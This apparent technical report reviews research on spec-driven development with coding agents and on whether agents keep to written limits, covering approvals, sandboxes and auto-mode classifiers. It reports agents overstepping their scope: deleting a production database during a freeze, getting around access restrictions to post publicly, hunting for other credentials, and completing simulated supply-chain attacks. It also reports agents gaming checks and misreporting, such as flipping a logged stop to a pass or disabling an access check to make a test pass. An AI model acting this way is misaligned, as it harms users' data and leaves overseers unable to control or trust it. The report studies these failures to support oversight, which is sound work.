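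A person can get this benefit without watching every test fail. Approving a list of expected results before the agent starts, as in Consort, serves much the same purpose as approving a spec. For the login feature, the reviewer would need to check that the test requires expiry after thirty minutes, but could let the agent decide whether to write that test before or after the code.

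## Specification-first workflows in real projects

In spec-driven development, the agent drafts a specification, a plan and a task list before it writes any code, and a person can correct each document. GitHub's Spec Kit is a popular tool for this. In *From Prompt to Process*, De Macedo (2026) counted about 107,000 GitHub stars for it in May 2026, the most of the six tools compared. Stars measure attention, however, and many people who star a project never use it.

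### One feature through Spec Kit

Suppose a team wants logins to expire after thirty minutes. The team first writes a constitution, Spec Kit's name for a file of principles that apply to every feature, such as a rule that every change to logins needs a test. A developer then runs one command for each step. The first two columns of this table follow *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), and the decisions in the last column are examples.

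| Command | What the agent produces | What a person could decide at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | A spec of the intended behaviour | Whether the thirty minutes start at login or at the user's last action |
| Plan | A technical plan, including the architecture and data model | Where to store the expiry time |
| Tasks | A list of small tasks that someone can check separately | Whether to leave a warning message for later |
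| Implement | The code | Whether to accept, correct or discard the result |

The first decision, how to interpret the request, is the easiest to miss. A request to log users out after thirty minutes leaves open when the thirty minutes start, which could determine whether someone is logged out halfway through a long form. A developer who finds the wrong interpretation in the spec can correct it by changing one sentence, but correcting it after the last step may mean changing code, tests and stored data.

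Spec Kit pauses between steps because the developer has to start each one, as Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues note in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026). The developer can edit a document before continuing, or stop the work by not running the next command, but nothing makes them read the spec first. Another command checks the documents against one another, which won't help if they all share the same wrong assumption. Once the agent starts coding, the spec is only advisory, and the agent might not follow it.

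OpenSpec is lighter and requires no approval at any step. It creates a short spec for each change and later merges it into a lasting spec for that part of the system. The BMAD Method is more structured, dividing planning, architecture and implementation into phases with specialised agents. This resembles the textbook division of roles that lowered scores in the ProgramBench experiment by Hu and colleagues, although they did not test BMAD.

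### What spec files contain

Agarwal and colleagues searched GitHub in July 2026 and found 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public repositories. Nearly all the files dated from 2025 or later. The practice has spread quickly, but the total overstates how many teams work this way, because a single app generator, caffeine.ai, had created 13,749 of the repositories, one for each app.

To study sustained use, the researchers selected 266 repositories that had at least ten stars and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) to their specs. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and analysed discussions on Reddit. OpenSpec produced 78% of the spec files in the selected repositories, so the results apply more to OpenSpec than to other tools.

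Under the guidelines for both OpenSpec and Spec Kit, implementation detail belongs in a separate document, not in the spec. But based on a language model's labels for 1,000 of the files, an estimated 78% of specs describe how to build the software as well as what it should do. In 58%, this detail fills at least a section. Three-quarters of the specs with such detail include specific functions, files, library versions or similar items.

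The interviews suggest two reasons for putting detail in a spec, matching the earlier distinction between missing ability and missing information. One practitioner's team explains how to build something where it expects AI to have "very low capability". Another includes the error codes of internal services, which an agent could not guess. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that specs may contain less how-to guidance as models improve. Information such as error codes should stay useful, though a team may be able to put it in an instruction file instead of repeating it in every spec.

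Implementation detail also goes out of date faster than a description of behaviour. If a developer renames the function that checks the login time, a spec that names the function becomes wrong even though the thirty-minute limit hasn't changed.

An estimated 82% of specs describe new features, and interviewees commonly skipped the process for small tasks and bugs. One interviewee said there was no time to write a spec when fixing an urgent production fault. Skipping the spec is sensible when a one-line fix would need several documents, but a small change can still alter behaviour that an older spec describes, leaving that spec wrong unless someone updates it.

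### Whether people read and update them

Specs and code can diverge in two ways. The agent may give users sixty minutes when the spec requires thirty, which Agarwal and colleagues call implementation drift. Or the team may later choose sixty minutes but leave thirty in the spec, which they call spec decay. An automated check might find the mismatch, but a person has to decide which number is right. An agent that follows an outdated spec could undo the team's decision. Agents in Xu and Wu's study similarly followed stale instruction files.

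In the selected repositories, 81.5% of spec files had only one recorded commit. Most of the files are OpenSpec's records of finished changes, which nobody is supposed to update, so this figure is weak evidence of neglect. Among the OpenSpec files that should stay current, 47% had one commit and 30% had three or more. Those with one commit may still be accurate if the behaviour they describe has never changed. The recorded history also omits commits made before a file moved to a new folder. Researchers would have to compare the specs with the code to find out how many are outdated.

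Practitioners disagree on whether every spec should stay current. Ten of those interviewed kept specs up to date as the system changed, six kept a growing record of past changes, and three discarded specs after implementation. Discarding a spec prevents it from misleading later agents, but also removes a record of why decisions were made, such as why logins last thirty minutes.

The approval steps depend on people reading the documents. Seven interviewees read specs in full, seven read parts or skimmed them, and five left the review mainly to other agents. Full review was more common in organisations where several people discussed a spec. The repositories show little sign of such discussion: 98.3% of the spec files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on specs. Teams may discuss specs elsewhere, so these figures probably understate human review.

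Skimming can be reasonable, because the decision about thirty minutes matters more than the order of the tasks. But if an agent writes the spec, code and tests, and no person checks the central decision, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three.

Of the 21 interviewees, 18 said specs made agents' work more reliable. They couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period, and people who volunteer for interviews about spec-driven development are probably more favourable to it than most. After months of spec-driven development, one team on Reddit wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". The team reported that its spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long.

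### An audit of approvals and checks

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the logs of a stricter process they had designed for Claude Code. The user must approve a record of the product decision, the spec, the plan and the task list in turn, each before the next stage can begin. A reviewer agent also checks each document against a fixed list of defects.

During implementation, the main agent gives each task to a separate agent with a list of the files that agent may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds an undeclared change. Almost all of these controls are advisory. The main agent itself runs the comparison, records the result and decides whether to continue.

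The audit covers nine features in seven projects, including a numerical solver, two books and the paper itself. The authors completed five features and 288 of 581 planned tasks. Claude Opus 5 produced nearly all the responses in the surviving transcripts.

On first review, the reviewer agent found a problem it classed as blocking in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specs. It often objected to technical claims without evidence, acceptance criteria that depended on taste, and verification steps that could not run as written, all of which are useful to fix before coding starts. But nobody checked which findings were real defects, and the reviewer may have been too strict. It found at least one defect in 106 of 111 reports, although it was instructed to expect none most of the time.

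The main agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 file checks:

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks |
|---|---|
| Cloud-sync program | 6 |
| Main agent, acting on the authors' requests or authorisation | 3 |
| Verification command that rebuilt files | 1 |
| Implementing agent, running an extra syntax check | 1 |

The check stopped the work in four of these cases, three of them because of changes by the sync program. In another case, the main agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original record survived. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the main agent had recorded as clean, so the total of 11 is too low.

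An approval step failed too. While revising a book, the main agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them. It took an ambiguous reply as permission and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. The main agent edited them and started work within two minutes, without asking the authors. They later ordered it to restore the original figures.

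Abdo and Brom don't report how often they rejected or changed a document at an approval step, so the audit can't show how much human approval improved the work. They only partly count their own involvement. Transcripts of the main agent's sessions survive for three projects, two of them only in part. In those transcripts, 27 of the 31 series of reviews began after a message from the authors, though in one project the main agent made 47 of 63 review requests without any new message. When another feature ended, the authors rejected five of the eight lessons the agent proposed to save for later work.

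The audit did not compare runs of the same tasks with and without the file list and the checks, so it can't measure what these controls prevent. The implementing agent left only one undeclared change in the project folder, but it might have behaved as well without the controls. The people who did the audit also designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code helped analyse logs it had written itself.

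These weaknesses cast more doubt on the favourable results than on the failures, because one case is enough to show that an agent can bypass an approval rule that exists only as text. Consort, described in the previous section, avoids this problem by using ordinary software to select the next step and judge the tests.

### Adding repository checks to Spec Kit

A spec can also be wrong about the existing code, for example by relying on a function that doesn't exist. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tried to reduce such errors by searching the repository for relevant code and conventions before each step. After each step, the system checked the result, for example by confirming that the files named in a plan existed or by running the project's tests.

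The experiment consisted of 128 runs, testing four set-ups on 32 features from five open-source projects. MiniMax-M2.5 did all the development work. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded each result from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness, style and maintainability, and the overall score is the average of these four grades.

| Workflow | Time limit | Without added checks | With added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
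| Straight to code | 40 minutes | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Spec, plan and task list first | 90 minutes | 3.51 | 3.66 |

The added checks raised the full workflow's score by 0.15, a small gain equivalent to one of the four grades rising by one point on three of every five features. The gain was statistically significant among features completed both with and without the checks, but the checks also lengthened those runs from an average of 24 minutes to 37.

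People who compared the results blind did not confirm the improvement. Of their 60 votes on pairs of results for six features, 19 favored the version without the added checks, 8 favored the version with them, and 33 were ties. Six features are too few to show that the checks made the code worse, but the votes are a reason not to rely on the model's grades alone.

The gain of 0.15 measures the value of the added checks, because both versions had a spec. The column without added checks gives the closest comparison between having a spec and having none. There, the full workflow scored only 0.05 higher, despite having more than twice the time limit. It scored higher in three projects and lower in two. This difference could easily be chance, and Taghavi and Bhavani report no significance test for it.

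The experiment also approved every plan automatically, so no person could correct a wrong decision. It therefore tests whether a model works better after writing several documents for itself. The results give little reason to expect a large gain, but they don't show what happens when a person reads and changes the spec.

### A before-and-after case report

Farrag describes a small pilot in which 14 engineers on three web projects worked with AI tools as usual for two months, then used Spec Kit for their more important changes for another two months. The typical feature took 6 to 9 working days with Spec Kit, compared with 8 to 12 before. Late fixes fell from 3–5 to 1–2 per work cycle of about two weeks.

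No team worked without Spec Kit during the second period, so better models or easier features could explain the change. The figures are also approximate and come from one company. The pilot is best read as a case report showing that a team can fit Spec Kit into ordinary work. Its most useful figure may be the 45 to 90 minutes it took to write the spec and plan for a medium-sized feature.

### When a spec is worth its cost

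The best reason to write a spec is to make a decision while it is easy to change. Some of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said they noticed what they had not yet decided when they read an agent's draft. The researchers suggest that much of the benefit may come from this thinking rather than from giving the agent a file. If so, a short conversation in plan mode could help nearly as much as a full set of documents. A spec that nobody reads, such as the ones Anthropic's planner agent wrote with no step for the user to overrule it, would lose most of this benefit.

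A spec also records what the team decided. Without one, a reviewer may not know whether the team chose a value in the code, such as thirty minutes, or the agent guessed it. Plans and task lists can also help with long work. In three of the projects Abdo and Brom studied, a session ran out of context, and the agent continued from the ticked tasks, the log and the approval status of each document.

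The same audit shows how easily people can overlook a record. In four tasks, the implementing agent noted that a book chapter never referred to two of its figures. The main agent copied each note into the log, but nobody acted until the authors noticed the omission while reading the chapter. More documentation would not have helped, because the log already contained the information.

For most features, the part of the spec that people approve can be very short. It needs to state the decisions users will notice, the limits on the change, and the conditions for accepting the result. The agent can write a separate implementation plan, which the team can discard once the code is finished. Where possible, the team should turn the acceptance conditions into tests, since a failing test is harder to overlook than an outdated sentence. A small bug fix usually needs none of this, unless it changes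 behaviour that an existing spec describes.

A longer spec makes sense when a mistake would have serious consequences or when several people have to agree. Some interviewees valued specs because product managers and developers could discuss the same document. But reading a longer spec takes time that reviewers also need for the code, and an early mistake can be harder to question once everyone has approved it. If the code follows a wrong decision in the spec, a reviewer who checks the code only against the spec will accept it.

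None of these studies varies the strength of the model, so they can't show whether specs become less useful as models improve. Taghavi and Bhavani used one model for all the development work. The interviews and Farrag's pilot cover periods when models were changing, but they can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of a spec.

Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the effect of giving an agent a spec from the effect of writing one. On the same tasks, some developers would write a spec and give it to the agent, others would write one but withhold it from the agent, and a third group would write none. Researchers would repeat the experiment with several versions of a model. If the agent did equally well with the spec withheld, the benefit would probably come from the developer's clearer thinking. A further comparison could remove only the implementation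 detail from the spec. If stronger models no longer needed that detail but still guessed wrong about the intended behaviour, teams could leave it out and keep the decisions about behaviour in their specs.

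## Do agents keep to written limits?

Specs, instruction files and skills can also contain advisory limits, such as "change only the login files". The ETH trial showed that agents readily use tools named in their instruction files. A limit may be harder to follow, because it can rule out an action that would help the agent finish the task.

### Instructions in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had followed 621 versions of instruction files from public repositories in 6,541 commits. One language model picked out the instructions that a program could check using the changed files, and another wrote a short script for each. The researchers kept a script only if it passed at least two test examples and another generated script largely agreed with it. They could test 2,053 instructions against at least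 one relevant commit.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% some of the time. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, which makes all-or-nothing results likely, but agents also followed most instructions that applied to at least five commits either always or never.

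| Type of instruction | Instructions tested | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Only the gap between implementation details and testing stayed statistically significant when the researchers excluded instructions with few relevant commits.

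The scripts were often wrong. One of the researchers read 94 of them and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which makes a script too strict. Others were too lenient and reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant. A faulty script tends to make the same mistake on every commit, so some of the instructions that agents "never" followed may be ones that the script checked incorrectly.

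Voria and colleagues found that Copilot followed 66.0% of its instructions on average, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. They didn't compare the models inside these products, so the study can't show whether stronger models follow instructions better. Copilot's lead may also reflect easier instructions, since they didn't adjust for differences in the content of each product's instruction files.

The study is also better evidence about conventions than about limits. A commit shows whether a function has the right kind of name, but not whether the agent queried a production database while doing the work. Only 18 of the tested instructions concerned security. Limits may be rare in these files. Abdo and Brom cite a rough count by Madatha in which fewer than 1% of agents' configuration files declared any permission boundaries.

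The ANCHOR benchmark comes closer to testing limits, with constraints on which files an agent may modify, the order of work, validation, tool use and reporting. The best system met 70.1% of the constraints, but met all of them on only 19.0% of tasks. That is roughly the rate we would expect if each task had five independent constraints and the system met each one 70% of the time (0.70^5 ≈ 0.17). A long list of rules can therefore give a team less control than the compliance rate for a single rule suggests.

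### Harmless tasks with room to overstep

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do unauthorised things while carrying out an innocent request. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old leftover but holds the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest. If an agent also deletes the credentials, the benchmark counts the run as overeager, even though the agent tidied the folder.

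The benchmark has 500 such scenarios. The researchers accepted a scenario only if scripted reckless behaviour broke more limits than scripted cautious behaviour, and if the task could be done without breaking any. Software then recorded each agent's commands and tool calls and compared the files before and after the run. The researchers switched off the prompts that normally ask a person to confirm an action, so the results show what agents do when nobody is there to refuse an action.

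| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more often than the other two models, but in every other harness it overstepped less often than GLM 4.6. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates of overstepping to its asking before it continues, but they didn't test this explanation separately, and they had turned off OpenHands' formal confirmation setting. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, so the low rates don't seem to come from doing less work.

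The 27.7% figure may rest on fewer than the stated 500 runs. The paper reports critical violations in 8.8% of runs, which would be 44 of 500, but counts only 14 critical violations in total. Those numbers would fit about 160 runs. The margin of error would then be about 7 points, still too small to explain the gap from OpenHands. The gap also appears with MiniMax.

Comparing two models from the same family tests more directly whether a stronger model oversteps less. In Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro was overeager in 16.9% of runs and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in 13.9%. The difference could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that the stronger model overstepped less.

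A team can't use these rates to predict how often its own agent will overstep, because every scenario contains something tempting. The rates may also be somewhat high. Two people reviewed 50 of the runs, including 25 that the software had flagged, and judged 6 of those 25 acceptable. A later benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model, but its scenarios are also designed to elicit that behaviour.

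### Whether stating the scope helps

Qu and colleagues also tested whether writing the limit down helps. In a pilot with 76 scenarios in Claude Code, they gave the agent each task twice, once with text stating what it was authorised to do and once without. The text cut the overeager rate from 17.1% to 0.0% with GLM 4.6, from 21.1% to 3.9% with MiniMax M2.7, and from 15.8% to 3.9% with Sonnet 4.6.

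The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where the researchers also varied the wording of the request, the files and the available temptations. GLM 4.6's rate was 14.4% in scenarios with no stated limit and 11.8% in those with an explicit limit. MiniMax's rates were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The researchers picked the pilot's scenarios by hand and regard its result as an upper bound. The full benchmark used different scenarios for the groups with and without a stated limit, about 167 in each, so chance alone could produce a gap of 7 points. A scope statement probably helps, but by less than 17 points, and it takes only a few lines.

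An agent can break an explicit written limit. In one log, GLM 4.6 was working in OpenHands with a prompt that stated what was out of scope, and a file in one folder contained the words "do not delete". The agent treated the folder as temporary leftovers and deleted it, including a database script that the scenario marked as needed for compliance.

### Two incidents with written instructions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his production database anyway. It told him he could not restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025) he recovered it manually.

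The agent said afterwards that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation on request without any reliable record of why it acted. The published accounts don't show whether the freeze instruction was still in the agent's context when it ran the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases to prevent such a deletion "categorically", Tom's Hardware reports. In this report's terms, the company replaced an advisory rule with an enforced one, a change that did not depend on knowing the cause of the deletion. Replit also developed a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

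The second incident involved a much stronger model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI says it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The test used a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around restrictions meant to block outside access, and opened a public pull request.

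OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. No customer lost anything, but the result would have been worse if the post had contained private code.

Earlier models had also failed to post on GitHub, but OpenAI says this was because they gave up when they met the restrictions. A test of those models would have recorded no violation, even though they may have been no more willing to obey the Slack rule. A weak model can appear to obey a limit when it only lacks the skill or persistence to break it.

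### Misunderstood, forgotten or overridden

An agent can break a written rule because it misunderstood the rule, lost track of it, or knowingly acted against it. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a team that only counts violations won't know which remedy to use.

| Failure | What the log might show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the rule | The agent reads the rule too narrowly, or follows a conflicting instruction | Name the files or actions, and state which instruction takes priority |
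| Lost track of the rule | The agent keeps the rule early in the session and breaks it later | Repeat the rule before the risky step, or use shorter sessions |
| Acted against the rule | The agent notes that an action is out of scope and does it anyway | Enforce the rule outside the model |

Misunderstanding is especially likely when nobody has stated the limit. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the user reported that a test was failing with the message "unauthorized" and asked the agent to make it pass. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the program's access check to let everyone through, then reported the problem as fixed. The researchers call this a rationalised strategic choice, but the published excerpt doesn't rule out that the model simply mistook the access check for the bug. A written instruction to leave the access rules unchanged would address that mistake.

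Agents are more likely to forget instructions as a session gets longer. OpenAI found this in its own models, and found that training its long-horizon model to remember instructions kept it within them for longer. A team can't retrain the model, but it can move a critical rule from the chat into a file that the harness reloads. It can also have software count the rounds when agents work in a loop. Abdo and Brom describe a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which two agents worked this way. When only the prompt stated the limit of 30 rounds, one loop ran for 67.

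The clearest evidence of agents breaking a rule comes from simulated cybersecurity tasks in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests, the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. Clearer wording or a reminder would probably not have helped, because the model had already identified the limit.

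One incident can combine several failures. The long-horizon model had two conflicting instructions about where to post, so it may have misjudged which one applied. The conflict can't explain why it then worked around the restrictions on outside access. A team could have removed the conflict by stating that the Slack rule overrides the benchmark's instructions, but it would still have needed a stronger barrier to outside access.

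A team can find out why an agent broke a rule by repeating the task in a disposable copy of the project, with the rule in the last message before the risky step. If the violations stop, the agent had probably lost track of the rule. If they continue, the team can ask the agent whether the rule forbids that action. A wrong answer suggests that the agent misunderstood the rule. An agent that answers correctly but still takes the action needs an enforced limit, such as a sandbox or a required approval.

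### Whether newer models obey better

AISI's simulations, which harmed no real systems, give one of the few comparisons between successive models. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people use) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that Astra was more willing to break rules, because the measure counts completed attacks, and a weaker model might start one and fail. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and notes that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. Still, the newer model broke the limit more often, so a team that relied on the written scope would have been less safe after upgrading.

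Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from a security company, reports a contrasting result from a separate simulation with 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. A model can therefore improve overall while doing more of what a particular team most wants to prevent.

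OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, seems to have become worse at keeping to its scope. The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also did not always report its actions accurately, so a user who relied on its report might have missed that it had exceeded its scope.

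The same model was better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes progress against "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying in scope. This is plausible, since a model that has learned to keep going can treat a permission error as an obstacle to get past, just like a broken test. The reports give no violation rates, so we can't tell how large the decline was.

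### Error rate and exposure

People who expect stronger models to need fewer limits usually have their better judgement in mind. A model that understands requests better should break fewer rules per action. But the risk also depends on how much damage one violation can do and, as with the dependency rules in OpenAI's Codex project, on how many chances the agent has to break the rule. If the agent breaks a rule with probability q on each action, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is:

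1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The numbers in this table are invented. The newer model is five times as reliable per action, but its owner also gives it a task twenty times as long:

| Model and task | Violations per 1,000 actions | Actions | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, short task | 1 | 50 | 4.9% |
| Newer model, same task | 0.2 | 50 | 1.0% |
| Newer model, long unattended task | 0.2 | 1,000 | 18.1% |

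The second row supports removing limits. A more reliable model makes a team's work safer if that work stays the same, and a stronger model may also need fewer steps for the same task. The third row shows how the team can lose that benefit by using the model's new abilities.

In Socket's figures, Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about 6 per 10,000. At that rate, a company that ran 100 similar tasks a day would see one roughly every 16 days. If Sol's 73 flags came from the same number of tasks, its rate was slightly more than twice Astra's. A company that switched from Sol to Astra would then see as many flags as before if it also ran slightly more than twice as many tasks.

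Real violations aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An agent that has misread a rule may break it at every opportunity, which concentrates many violations in a few sessions. An agent that forgets its instructions becomes less reliable as the session continues. An agent may also try again after each refusal, and a barrier that stops 99% of attempts is much weaker against an agent that makes a hundred.

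Mistakes also tend to do more damage when nobody is watching the agent. If it deletes the wrong file early in an overnight run, it may build hours of further work on that mistake, whereas a developer who saw the deletion could stop the agent and restore the file. OpenAI found that checking each action separately isn't enough in long runs, because steps that look acceptable alone can add up to something the user would never have approved.

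A team deciding whether to drop a limit should ask how often the agent will have a chance to break it and whether anyone could undo the result. The team can probably drop a rule against refactoring unrelated code if the new model rarely does it, since a reviewer can reject the change. It should keep the rule that protects the production database even if the new model breaks it a tenth as often as the old one did, and should enforce that rule before letting the agent work overnight.

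## Permissions, approvals and human review

Something outside the model has to enforce any limit that must hold overnight. A team can put a resource out of the agent's reach, block particular actions as the agent attempts them, keep a finished change from merging, or make sure someone can undo it. These methods differ in what they let people control and in how long the agent or its users must wait.

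### Six controls and their delays

| Control | What it lets people control | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials | Which actions the agent may take | Set-up time, then none until the agent needs more access |
| Sandbox | Which actions the agent may take | Set-up time, and more for each new tool or service |
| Blocked commands | Which actions the agent may take | Almost none, unless the block is a mistake |
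| Approval prompts | Which actions the agent may take; for a plan, what gets built | The agent waits for a person each time |
| Required checks before merging | Checking the result; how the agent builds, if a check covers a convention | Minutes for tests, possibly days for a human reviewer |
| Rollback | Correcting the result | None until something goes wrong |

Restricted credentials, such as an account that opens only a test database, probably give the most protection for the least delay. But the agent may still look for other credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that got a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Teams therefore also have to keep stronger credentials out of the agent's reach.

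Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration. Developers can also think a sandbox is stricter than it is. Yan (2026) explains in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* that a list of allowed internet domains in Claude Code blocks nothing unless the developer also turns on a stricter setting. A team should try a forbidden request from inside the sandbox before relying on it.

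Blocking a command is quick, but many rules don't correspond to a command. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control for each security rule. About 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. A permission rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking the command, but enforcing "Never commit secrets or tokens" requires software that can recognise a secret. Yan did not count hooks or other added code, so teams could enforce more of these rules with some work. The search missed about a third of the security rules, so the percentages apply only to those it found.

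A required check is a control only if a change can't merge without passing it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. A team can test its gate by submitting a change that should fail.

Code is easy to roll back because version control keeps the earlier versions. Data needs a backup that the agent cannot delete along with the original. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the agent could reach both. Sending an email or publishing a password cannot be undone, so those actions need a barrier beforehand.

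### Why people approve almost everything

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, and the August article argues for replacing most of the prompts.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If 5 requests in 1,000 are out of scope, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99.5%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Plans give people more to disagree with than routine commands do, but the rejection rate suggests that users are willing to refuse when they face a real decision.

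An experiment provides better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

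These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the command ran. Developers might be more careful with their own files, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often they would catch a mistake. The fall during the session is more informative, since the testers had little at stake throughout. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the beginning.

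Many users also avoid the approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A team that requires approval for every action may therefore end up with less supervision than one that rarely requires it.

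### Asking about fewer actions

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 of which are out of scope. One team asks its reviewer to check every action, and the reviewer gets tired and catches 40% of the out-of-scope ones. Another team asks its reviewer to check only about 50 risky actions, which include 4 of the 5 out-of-scope ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those 4.

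| | Ask about everything | Ask about risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Bad actions the reviewer sees | 5 | 4 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 40% | 90% |
| Bad actions stopped, on average | 2 | 3.6 |

The second team stops more bad actions with 50 prompts than the first does with 1,000. It also spends less time on review, because a minute on each of 50 prompts takes 50 minutes, while ten seconds on each of 1,000 takes nearly three hours.

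The second reviewer stops more bad actions than the first only if the 50 include at least 3 of the 5 bad ones. If they included only 2, the second reviewer would stop 1.8 on average, slightly fewer than the first. The bad action that isn't sent for review needs another control, such as a sandbox or a backup.

The 90% is the most doubtful number. The paid testers caught only about 17% even early in a session, so a short list of prompts doesn't guarantee careful reading. With the testers' rates instead of the invented ones, asking about every action would stop about 0.3 of the 5 bad actions, and asking only about the risky ones would stop about 0.7. Selective prompts would still do better, but neither approach would protect a team well. Explaining in the prompt what the command would delete, and whether anyone could restore it, might help more than reducing the number of prompts further.

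Agents may take few irreversible actions that would need human approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API were irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context. Actions that change nothing, such as reading customer records, can still be out of scope.

### What an automated approver misses

In auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. In the version Anthropic described in March, the agent could read files and edit files inside the project without approval, because version control lets the user review the edits. The classifier evaluated other actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It did not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent could not use them to get an action approved.

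| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted (March) | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (March) | 5.7% |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers (August) | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company (August) | 7% |

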